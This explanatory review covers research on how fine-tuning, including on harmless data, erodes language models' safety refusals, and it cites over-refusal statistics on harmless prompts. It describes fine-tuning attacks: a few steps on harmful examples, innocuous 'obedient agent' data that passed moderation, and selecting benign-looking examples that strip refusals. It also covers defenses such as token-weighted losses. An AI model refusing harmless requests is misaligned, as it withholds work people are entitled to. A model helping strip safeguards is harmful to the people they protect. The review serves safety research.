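# How Small Changes in Fine-Tuning Weaken a Language Model's Learned Refusals

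## How refusal is trained and what later fine-tuning changes

A chat model is a language model trained to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, such as requests for working malware. Refusal is learned, and it depends on the same weights (the model's adjustable numbers) as everything else the model does. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a small and specialized set of examples, and it changes those weights. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new examples are harmless. Most measurements since then come from open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, so they are a weaker guide to the largest commercial systems.

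### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A pretrained model has little tendency to refuse. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful requests to the pretrained Llama-2-7B, and 68.6% of its answers were harmful. The chat version, which had been through safety training, gave no harmful answers.

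Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to teach refusal. Developers collect requests, write the answer they want for each, and train the model to give that answer a higher probability. Training lowers a quantity called the fine-tuning loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the written answer, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that token after the request and the earlier tokens. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the data as a mixture of ordinary requests with helpful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The loss has no separate term for safety, so the model is trained to imitate refusals in the same way as helpful answers.

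A model can learn to refuse from relatively few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) rewrote 2,000 hostile questions as instructions and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe replies, most of them refusals. In one pair, the reply to "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house" is an apology and an offer of lawful help. They added between 100 and 2,000 such pairs to 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers, and trained LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture. Without the added pairs, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness scores began to fall at 100 pairs, and 500 to 1,000 pairs lowered them substantially.

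Preference training usually follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. The developer then adjusts the chat model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood after SFT. The second part is a KL penalty. It grows as the new model's output probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. If the people comparing answers prefer refusals to harmful answers, refusals earn more reward.

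Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the RLHF objective, needs no separate reward model. It works directly on pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\big], \qquad s_j = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}$$

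The score $s_j$ is positive when the model gives answer $y_j$ a higher probability than the reference model does, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model, compared with the reference model, shifts probability toward the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is a refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of safety training in Hausa, adding DPO after SFT lowered the false refusal rate to 11%, while the models still refused every harmful request.

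DPO does not inherently promote safety, though. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports on models trained with DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. Refusal of harmful requests fell by an average of 6.8 or 9.1 percentage points, depending on the data used at the end of pretraining.

This training mainly changes the opening words of the model's replies. In their 2024 paper, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful requests. When they made the pretrained model, which had no safety training, begin its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training can therefore get most of its effect by making a few opening tokens more likely, and both SFT and RLHF allow this. SFT examples rarely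 include an answer that starts to help and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful openings that would lower its reward.

### Why people train the model again

An aligned model, meaning a chat model that has had its developer's safety training but no further fine-tuning, is often a starting point for more training. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, recommends the method for classification, nuanced translation, producing output in a fixed format and correcting failures to follow instructions. It suggests starting with 50 examples, and the minimum is 10. Microsoft notes that a fine-tuned model needs fewer instructions in each prompt, which makes each call shorter and cheaper. Developers also train their own models in stages. The recipe for the reasoning models in *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model family, runs from supervised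 fine-tuning to direct preference optimization to reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and each stage changes the weights set by the earlier ones.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning service to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop accepting new training jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. While the service runs, OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers fail. When people download an open model and fine-tune it at home, the only safety checks are the ones they run themselves.

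### The update and its parts

Nearly every method of fine-tuning repeats one small calculation. At step $k$ the weights change as follows:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k \nabla_\theta \Big[\sum_{i \in B_k}\sum_t w_{i,t}\,\ell_{i,t}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta)\Big]$$

The term $\ell_{i,t}(\theta) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t})$ is the loss on one token of one example. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in weight space in which the bracketed quantity rises fastest, so the minus sign makes the update lower that quantity. A person or software has to choose what each remaining symbol stands for.

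| Part | Symbol | Ordinary choice | Example of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | $i$ | Task data only | Replay: mix in refusals and safe answers |
| Token weights | $w_{i,t}$ | Equal for all answer tokens, zero for the request | Lower weights on the first few answer tokens |
| Added terms | $\lambda R(\theta)$ | None | A KL penalty toward the aligned model |
| Step size (learning rate) | $\eta_k$ | $2\times10^{-5}$ in the official Llama-2 recipe | A few times larger or smaller |
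| Number of steps | $k$ | One to five passes over the data | Stop earlier |
| Grouping and order | $B_k$ | Random batches, fixed by a seed | A different batch size, seed or sorting |

The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as how the data is shuffled. An epoch is one pass over the whole data set.

Preference training fits the same formula. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the DPO gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. Both changes are scaled by the same factor, which is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. In the notation above, the tokens of the two answers have weights of equal size, positive for the preferred answer and negative for the rejected one, and both weights move toward zero as the model learns the pair.

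The formula is a simplification, because common optimizers such as AdamW rescale the gradient separately for each weight, using a running record of earlier gradients. The actual step therefore does not point exactly along the current batch's gradient.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to some of the model's matrices. A frozen matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns becomes $W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. Bianchi and colleagues used $r = 4$. For a matrix 4,096 wide, as in LLaMA 7B, that leaves 32,768 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. $B$ normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model, while $A$ starts from random values that depend on the seed. Microsoft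 uses LoRA in its hosted service because it is faster and cheaper.

LoRA limits the directions in which a weight matrix can move but not how far it moves, since a higher learning rate or a larger $\alpha$ lengthens the move. This complicates comparisons with full fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. The model answered 6.2% of harmful requests before this training, 75.4% after full fine-tuning, and 2.4% after LoRA. But the LoRA runs also used four times the learning rate and batches of 32 examples instead of 20, so the low rank was only one of three differences. After LoRA training on 5,000 examples, the model answered 44.8% of harmful requests.

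### How researchers measure refusal

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing. Many papers call it the attack success rate, even where nobody is attacking anything. For a test set $H$ it is

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}[\text{the judge marks the answer to } x \text{ as harmful}]$$

and so it depends on the requests and on the judge as well as on the model.

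Three request sets recur in this literature. AdvBench is a list of blunt harmful instructions from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. HarmBench is a later and broader collection for the same purpose. HEx-PHI, which Qi and colleagues built for their 2023 study, has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories that they took from the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The choice of set can greatly change how much refusal a model appears to lose. In the Chatbot Arena experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, the models that lost 9.1 points of refusal on average lost only 1.6 points on AdvBench, but 15.5 on the unsafe prompts of another set, XSTest.

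The simplest way to judge answers is keyword matching, which counts an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". Another way is to have a language model evaluate the request and the answer together. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the usage policy and a scale from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (it fully complies), and their harmfulness rate counts only answers scored 5. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the judge. These methods measure different things under similar names, and automated judges also make mistakes. On the same outputs of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, keyword matching gave 44.6% and the GPT-4 judge gave 31.8%.

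Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers have to report it alongside harmful compliance, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on harmful compliance. XSTest includes safe prompts written to provoke over-refusal, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The LLaMA 7B model that Bianchi and colleagues trained with 2,000 safety examples refused more than half of 50 such prompts. The training data is the likely cause. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) found exaggerated refusal when the safety data contained only harmful requests, and *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to words like "inject" or "execute", which appear in both harmful requests and ordinary questions about databases.

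*WildGuard* (2024) presents a classifier that separately labels harmful requests, harmful answers and refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) uses that classifier to score refusals on a test set of 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Qwen3Guard's developers did not use their own classifier for the safety score, in case training had taught the model to satisfy that classifier in particular.

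### What counts as a small change

Papers on this subject often report that a "small" change did large damage, and they mean at least four different things by it.

Some researchers call a fine-tuning change small when it uses few examples. Guo and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 256 refusals, which brought its harmful compliance rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark to 0%. They then trained it on 100 examples from the Alpaca dataset, and the rate rose to 85.7%.

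Others mean few steps. Qi and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and watched the rate climb from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Examples and steps are easy to confuse. Guo and colleagues went through their 100 examples five times in batches of 20, which makes 25 steps, and the same schedule on 5,000 examples makes 1,250. Yet for the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the longer run ended at 71.2% harmful compliance, slightly below the 75.4% of the short one. (The longer run also cut the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to 28%, so by then it had lost much more than refusal.)

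A third meaning of "small change" is a short distance in parameter space. In the 2023 study, five AdamW steps at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$ on ten harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate of Llama-2-7b-Chat from 0.3% to 50%. AdamW moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so no weight can have moved by much more than 0.00025. Over nearly 7 billion weights, however, this bound allows a straight-line distance of about 20. Whether the change counts as small depends on the measure, and neither figure shows how far the model's outputs moved.

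Finally, a change can be small in the sense that it affects a setting an ordinary user would not think about, such as the batch size, the random seed, or whether the loss is averaged over tokens or examples. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only such setting a customer could control.

### Accidents and attacks

The same formula applies whether a company is teaching its support bot a house style or a person is trying to remove a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues sorted the risk into three levels. In the first, an attacker trains the model on harmful requests with harmful answers. In the second, the attacker uses data that contain nothing harmful. Qi and colleagues used ten such examples to teach the model that it was an "absolutely obedient agent", and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of them. The third level is benign fine-tuning,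 in which the data contain no harmful requests or answers and there is no bad intent. Accidental damage falls into this level.

Content alone does not show which case applies, since the ten obedience examples looked harmless. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies a borderline case. It constructs harmless requests that the aligned model wrongly refuses, pairs them with harmless answers, and examines when training on these pairs leads the model to answer harmful requests too. A well-meaning developer trying to fix over-refusal might assemble much the same data.

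Experiments with harmful data help show how refusal weakens, but their results can't be used to estimate how much damage fine-tuning does by accident. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, training on 100 harmful examples raised the harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 80%, while one pass over the harmless Alpaca dataset with the official settings raised it to 16.1%. Guo and colleagues got 75.4% from 100 harmless examples, close to the 80% from harmful ones, but they used a different model and judge, a learning rate two and a half times the official Llama-2 one, and five passes over the data instead of one.

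## Which harmless training data weaken refusal

Researchers have fine-tuned aligned models on harmless data ranging from general instructions to arithmetic problems and news summaries. The effect on refusals varies widely, and fine-tuning on the same data set can remove many of a model's refusals in one study and none in another. Most of the evidence comes from open models with 3 to 13 billion weights. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the main exception.

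### General instruction data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested benign fine-tuning on popular public data. They trained Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on Alpaca and, separately, on Dolly, a similar collection of general instructions. They also connected Llama-2 to an image encoder and trained it on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about images. Each model received the HEx-PHI requests before and after training. The system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) was the same both times, so it cannot explain the change in behavior.

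| Model | Training data | Fully harmful answers before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each data set has its own system prompt. All five runs weakened refusal, though even the worst-affected model gave fully harmful answers to fewer than a third of the requests. Fine-tuning consistently weakened refusal more for requests about malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other requests, perhaps because the original safety data covered those topics less well.

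Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training on helpful answers may upset the balance between helpfulness and caution. Neither explanation shows which harmless data will do the most damage, and experiments have ranked the same datasets differently. Alpaca did more damage than Dolly to both models in the 2023 study. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the full sets and found the reverse, with harmful compliance of 34.6% after Alpaca and 44.8% after Dolly. These are averages over five seeds, with standard deviations of 9.2 and 8.2 points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

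### Narrow task data

Many developers fine-tune for one task, with a fixed format and a correct answer for every example. Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, tested seven such data sets, including GSM8K (grade-school math problems), HellaSwag (choosing the best continuation of a passage) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions). Most of the runs used Llama-2-7B-Chat, with LoRA, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and one epoch. In these runs, when the data kept their usual format, none of the trained models gave a harmful answer to any of the 520 AdvBench requests. On a second set of harmful questions, the rate of harmful answers fell slightly, from 19% for the original model to between 14% and 18%. GPT-3.5, after training on questions about everyday physical reasoning, gave harmful answers to 0.19% of the AdvBench requests.

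Eiras and colleagues concluded that people who train on task data are unlikely to produce a harmful model by accident. They contrasted their own results of zero with Qi and colleagues' 2023 results for Alpaca and Dolly. The comparison is loose, because the 2023 study updated all the model's weights and used different requests. The two kinds of data may still differ in their effect, since in a grid of 138 models instruction data weakened refusal far more often than task data did.

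In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion about accidents. Like the earlier study, they used LoRA and one epoch, and three of their seven tasks were the same. But they trained three newer models and tried a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$ as well as $2\times10^{-5}$. The higher rate weakened refusal more in all three models on most tasks. It also usually gave higher task accuracy, so an ordinary developer has a good reason to choose it.

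The starting model also mattered. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 refused substantially less often even after training at the lower rate. Its safety training was weak to begin with. Before any fine-tuning, it answered 65.5% of harmful requests on the DirectHarm4 benchmark, compared with 12.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 9.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training at the higher rate, harmful compliance averaged 78.8% for Mistral, 20.2% for Llama-3 and 19.1% for Qwen. These averages cover seven tasks and three benchmarks, so subtracting the DirectHarm4 figures from them would not give the increase.

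Three studies used GSM8K, and their settings help explain the disagreement.

| Study | Starting model | Problems | Epochs | Learning rate | Harmful compliance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiras and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 7,473 | 1 | $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100 | 5 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 41.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 7,168 | 1 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 31.0% |
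| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7,168 | 1 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 15.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 7,168 | 1 | $2\times10^{-4}$ | 90.3% |

The first two rows are the most useful comparison because they share the same model, source of problems and 520 test requests. The model that ended at 0% had processed about fifteen times as many examples, counting repeats, so the amount of data cannot explain the gap. The remaining differences are in how the training ran and in the judge that scored the answers. The judge is unlikely to account for a gap of 41 points, since a person who checked 120 verdicts from the judge that Eiras and colleagues used agreed with 92.5% of them. The 41% figure also varied widely across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points.

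The gentler training clearly taught the model HellaSwag, raising its accuracy from 27% to 94%, and the model gave no harmful answers on AdvBench afterwards. On WinoGrande, a set of questions with two options each, accuracy only went from 50.9% to 52.0%, which is barely better than guessing. The absence of harmful answers after WinoGrande training is therefore little evidence of what would happen if the model had learned the task. Zhang and colleagues' Llama-3 reached 84.6% on WinoGrande at the higher learning rate, and its harmful compliance afterwards was 16.5%.

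The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A model with strong safety training can learn a narrow task under gentle settings and keep its refusals, but weaker models or more forceful training may not give the same result. Task data are also not always safer than general instructions. Using the same small-scale settings for all three datasets, He et al. found that 100 random GSM8K problems weakened refusals much more (41.0%) than 100 random examples from Alpaca (13.0%) or Dolly (8.2%).

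*SafeTune* (2026), which presents a software library for finding and repairing lost refusal, found a similar pattern across a wider range of models and domains. It compared 16 models, each fine-tuned with LoRA for one epoch on harmless data, with the versions they started from. Fifteen of the 16 refused less on average across seven benchmarks, and the largest drop was 64.5 percentage points. The size of the drop depended on both the model and the domain, so a developer cannot predict it from the domain alone.

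### Data in other languages

Nearly all of this work used English. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports on Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3 models trained on harmless data in nine languages. The training language and the test language both had a strong effect, and harmful compliance rose fourfold in some combinations. Training in other languages often changed the models' internal states less than training in English did, but these smaller changes still pushed models toward complying too readily or refusing too much. A developer who tests only in English could miss either problem.

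The loss of refusal did not follow the models' scores on general ability, which is evidence against the explanation that fine-tuning simply damages the model. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) tests this explanation more directly. Training on its instruction data lowered the model's score on the task it was trained for from 6.32 to 5.89, and in one run the rate of unsafe answers in Korean rose by 14.1 points. When the researchers replaced the learned change in the weights with random changes of the same size, the Korean rate moved by only 0.3 points up or down. They also trained a model called Tiny Aya Global to summarize news. It got better at summarizing, but its rate of unsafe answers in Korean still rose by 4.5 points. An automatic safety classifier produced these rates, and the paper questions how far such scores can be trusted. But the same classifier also scored the answers from the randomly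 changed models, so a general bias in its scoring would not explain why only the learned change had an effect.

### Resemblance to harmful data

If the content of a data set is harmless and its type is a poor guide, the cause may lie in how individual examples change the weights. He and colleagues proposed that some harmless examples act like harmful ones during training. Suppose a model takes one plain gradient step on a harmless example $z$, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The loss on a harmful example $z'$ then falls by approximately

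$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The right-hand side is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. In that case, learning the harmless example also makes the harmful answer more likely.

To test this, He and colleagues ranked the examples in Alpaca by their similarity to a few harmful ones and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the top 100. They measured similarity by comparing either gradients or the model's internal states. The model complied with 66.5% of harmful requests after training on the gradient selection and 71.0% after training on the internal-state selection, compared with 13.0% after training on 100 random examples. Training on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the selected harmless data weakened refusal at least as much.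 The same selections also weakened refusal more than random examples did in Llama-2-13B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

Lists and arithmetic were common among the selected examples. When He and colleagues changed only the layout of 100 randomly chosen answers, harmful compliance rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Filtering a data set by topic would miss an effect like this.

The same paper contains strong evidence that similarity to harmful examples does not, by itself, predict which data weaken refusal. When the researchers ranked Alpaca only by gradient similarity to harmful examples, the 100 least similar examples did as much damage as the 100 most similar (53.1% against 46.6%). On Dolly, the least similar did far more (47.9% against 4.9%). The ranking worked only when it also accounted for how much each example differed from a safe reply. On GSM8K, ranking by the model's internal states gave the wrong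 order, with 18.3% after training on the closest problems and 47.3% after training on the most distant.

The similarities were also very small. On a scale from −1 to 1, the gradients of list examples had a similarity of 0.05 to the harmful gradients, those of GSM8K problems 0.01, and those of random examples about −0.04. In other experiments, random subsets did as much damage as selected ones. Resemblance to harmful data can help find damaging examples in a particular data set, but the evidence does not show that it generally causes the damage.

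### Unusual examples and short answers

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for damaging examples without using harmful data as a reference. They reasoned that an aligned model's ordinary training keeps it within a safe region, and that unusual examples might push it out. To measure how unusual an example is, they used the formula above with that example in both places. This gives the squared length of the example's gradient, which is large when the model would have to change a lot to learn the example.

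Researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 outliers from either Alpaca or Dolly, then had GPT-4 score its answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more harmful answers. The average score was 3.47 after training on the Alpaca outliers and 3.71 after training on the Dolly outliers. Training on random examples gave averages of 1.13 and 1.21, about the same as the original model's 1.18. These results support the idea that unusual examples weaken refusal more than random ones do.

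But those scores come from a corrected version of the measure, and the reason for the correction weakens the explanation. In the original version, more than 90% of the selected examples had very short answers. Guan and colleagues then trained on randomly chosen examples with answers of fewer than four tokens, and refusal also collapsed. The models became much less useful as well. For example, when asked for an addictive medicine, a model trained on one-word answers would reply with only the name of a drug.

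Refusal depends mostly on a reply's opening tokens, and a three-token answer trains only those tokens. The correction scores longer answers higher, so it favors examples that are both unusual and long. Its success therefore does not show which property matters. The original measure may have been detecting how strongly an example trains the opening tokens. The same effect could also explain part of He and colleagues' result, since a list answer trains the model to begin with something other than an apology.

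### Requests the model used to refuse

*Safety Offset Learning* hypothesizes that training a model to answer harmless requests it used to refuse can also make it answer harmful ones. The best test used four versions of the same 100 harmless examples. The answers were identical, but the requests were worded differently, which made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more or less likely to refuse them before training. The higher the initial refusal rate, the higher the average harmfulness score after training, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

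| Initial refusal of the training requests | Harmfulness score after training |
|---|---|
| 6% | 1.07 |
| 18% | 1.62 |
| 49% | 1.72 |
| 88% | 2.03 |

Training on the same examples with their original requests gave 1.00. Since the answers never changed, their length and layout cannot explain the trend. Each version had only one training run, so the small difference between the middle two scores could be due to chance.

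A second experiment shows that initial refusal alone is a poor predictor of later harmful compliance. Across nine data sets that provoked refusal in different ways, the correlation between the two was only 0.10. In two of the data sets, the model initially refused 91% and 94% of the requests, but harmful compliance ended at 69% for one and 5% for the other. The researchers think the model sometimes learns a narrow exception, such as ignoring a particular feature of the requests, and keeps its general tendency to refuse. They cannot tell in advance whether a given data set allows such an exception.

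The hypothesis also doesn't easily explain damage from ordinary data. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct initially refused only 2% of the examples that He and colleagues had selected from Alpaca. Training on them still raised its HarmBench score to 2.24, compared with 1.69 after training on general examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Those general examples did very little harm, leaving the AdvBench scores of three newer models between 1.00 and 1.13. All of these runs used LoRA. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did far more damage to the same Llama model in Guo and colleagues' experiment, so the low scores may reflect the training method as much as the data.

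One control kept the unusual requests but trained the model to refuse them. If learning to answer these requests is what weakens refusal, harmful compliance should stay low. It did, but the result is uninformative because the models also refused most ordinary requests. In a separate test, one version refused all of them and the other refused 66.5%.

For a developer trying to reduce over-refusal, the amount of refusal-provoking data matters. In runs of 1,000 examples with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, harmful compliance stayed between 11% and 15% when up to half of the examples came from the refusal-provoking set, but reached 94% when all of them did.

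The weight changes in this study are also relevant to He and colleagues' explanation. In one group of the model's matrices, researchers compared the change caused by the refusal-provoking data with the changes caused by two sets of openly harmful data, and found similarities of 0.14 and 0.30. The similarities for ordinary harmless data were nearly the same, at 0.11 and 0.29, although the two harmless data sets had very different effects on refusal. The gap was larger, but still small, among the weights where the two harmless updates differed most.

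### Safety data

Mixing examples of refusal into the training data is a common way to protect a model, but it can increase harmful compliance. Zhang and colleagues added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Llama-3's average harmful compliance fell from 20.2% to 7.5% with random examples from Aegis, a public safety data set, but rose from 20.2% to 59.2% with random examples from BeaverTails, another such set. The pattern was the same for Qwen2.5.

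Part of the problem is that some of the "safe" answers in BeaverTails are unsafe. In one example, a user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the answer starts to offer advice. Llama-3 had refused that request on its own, so training on the example would teach it to stop refusing. Such examples are not strictly harmless, but a developer who relied on the data set's label would not know that. Bad answers are probably not the whole problem, because a method that used a classifier to select refusals and balanced them by topic still left Llama-3 at 27.9%, worse than adding no safety data.

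Zhang and colleagues did better by choosing examples where the model's own reply was least like a refusal. With BeaverTails, this brought Llama-3 down to 13.7% (another table in the paper gives 17.2%). In a simpler experiment that supports this principle, they divided harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, and used the same one-sentence refusal as the training answer for every request. For all three models, training on the requests the model had been answering gave better protection. This matches *Safety Offset Learning*, where training affected refusal more when the new answer contradicted what the model would have done. In tests with GSM8K, however, lower harmful compliance generally came with more over-refusal.

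Choosing the longest safety answers was a bad strategy. With Aegis, it raised Llama-3's harmful compliance to 53.7%, compared with 7.5% for random examples. Eiras and colleagues had seen something similar in Llama-3-8B. Its harmful compliance on AdvBench rose from 0% to 39.4% when they added the 100 longest safety examples to a harmless task, but stayed at 0% with ordinary safety examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens don't strengthen the signal to refuse because they come after the answer's opening words.

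## How much each token counts in the loss

Ordinary fine-tuning weights all answer tokens equally, but tokens to which the model assigns low probability usually have larger gradients and so influence training more. In an aligned model, the largest gradients tend to fall on the first few answer tokens, which also matter most for refusal. Giving those tokens less weight can greatly limit the damage from harmful training data. The evidence that this helps with harmless data is weaker, and in the best-known experiment a gentler start to training worked almost as well.

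### Why the opening tokens matter most

If safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply, a model that has already begun a harmful answer should tend to continue it. Qi and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving Llama-2-7B-Chat the start of a harmful answer and letting the model finish it. Without that start, it gave almost no harmful answers. It gave them 42.1% of the time when supplied with the first five tokens and 57.0% of the time when supplied with forty.

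The same paper compared the chat model's token-by-token predictions with those of its pretrained version on harmful answers to the HEx-PHI requests. The KL divergence between the two models' predictions, the measure of difference that a KL penalty uses, was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer.

Fine-tuning also had its largest effects on the first few answer tokens. Before training on 100 harmful examples, the model's loss was much higher on these tokens than on later ones because it predicted a refusal. The gradients were larger there too. After a few steps, the model's predictions on HEx-PHI differed most from the original model's at those positions. Harmful compliance in this run reached 87.9% after six steps.

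Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern of gradients with two harmless datasets: SAMSum, which pairs chat conversations with summaries, and SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. An aligned model usually opens a helpful answer with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in these datasets go straight to the summary or query. The model therefore assigns their first tokens very low probability, even though no refusal is involved.

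Ten steps of training raised harmful compliance from 1.5% to 22.1% on SAMSum and to 13.6% on SQL Create Context. After more than 600 steps, the rates were 25.5% and 14.9%, so most of the increase came in the first ten steps. Qi and colleagues suggest that the large early updates to how the model opens helpful answers also change how it opens refusals. The timing fits this explanation, but many things about a model change fastest at the start of training. A stronger test is to limit how much fine-tuning changes the model's predictions for the opening tokens and check whether it still refuses harmful requests.

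### A weight that shrinks as training proceeds

To run that test, Qi and colleagues changed the loss on each token. Their version compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of the aligned model:

$$\ell_t = \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\!\left(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t}\right), \qquad \Delta_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

$\Delta_t$ is negative when training has made the token more likely than it was in the aligned model. The constant $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the loss reacts, and it can differ from one position to the next. Only the second part of $\Delta_t$ depends on $\theta$, so the chain rule gives

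$$\nabla_\theta \ell_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta_t = -\,w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(\beta_t\Delta_t)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a token weight $w_t$. At the start of training the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and $w_t = 1$. The weight falls toward 0 as the token becomes likelier than it was, and rises toward 2 if the token becomes less likely.

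Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.10. Then $\Delta_t = \log 0.01 - \log 0.10 = -2.30$. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is $2\sigma(-4.61)$, or about 0.02, and the token barely affects the update. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2\sigma(-0.23)$, or about 0.89, and training continues nearly as usual.

As $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the ordinary loss plus a constant. When $\beta_t$ is very large, the loss approaches $2\max(\Delta_t, 0)$, which has a gradient only for tokens that have become less likely than in the aligned model.

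The weight never turns negative, so this loss can slow the increase in a token's probability but cannot reverse it. The loss also applies only to tokens in the training data, not directly to how the model would respond to a harmful request, so its effect on refusal has to be measured.

### What the constraint does to refusal and task performance

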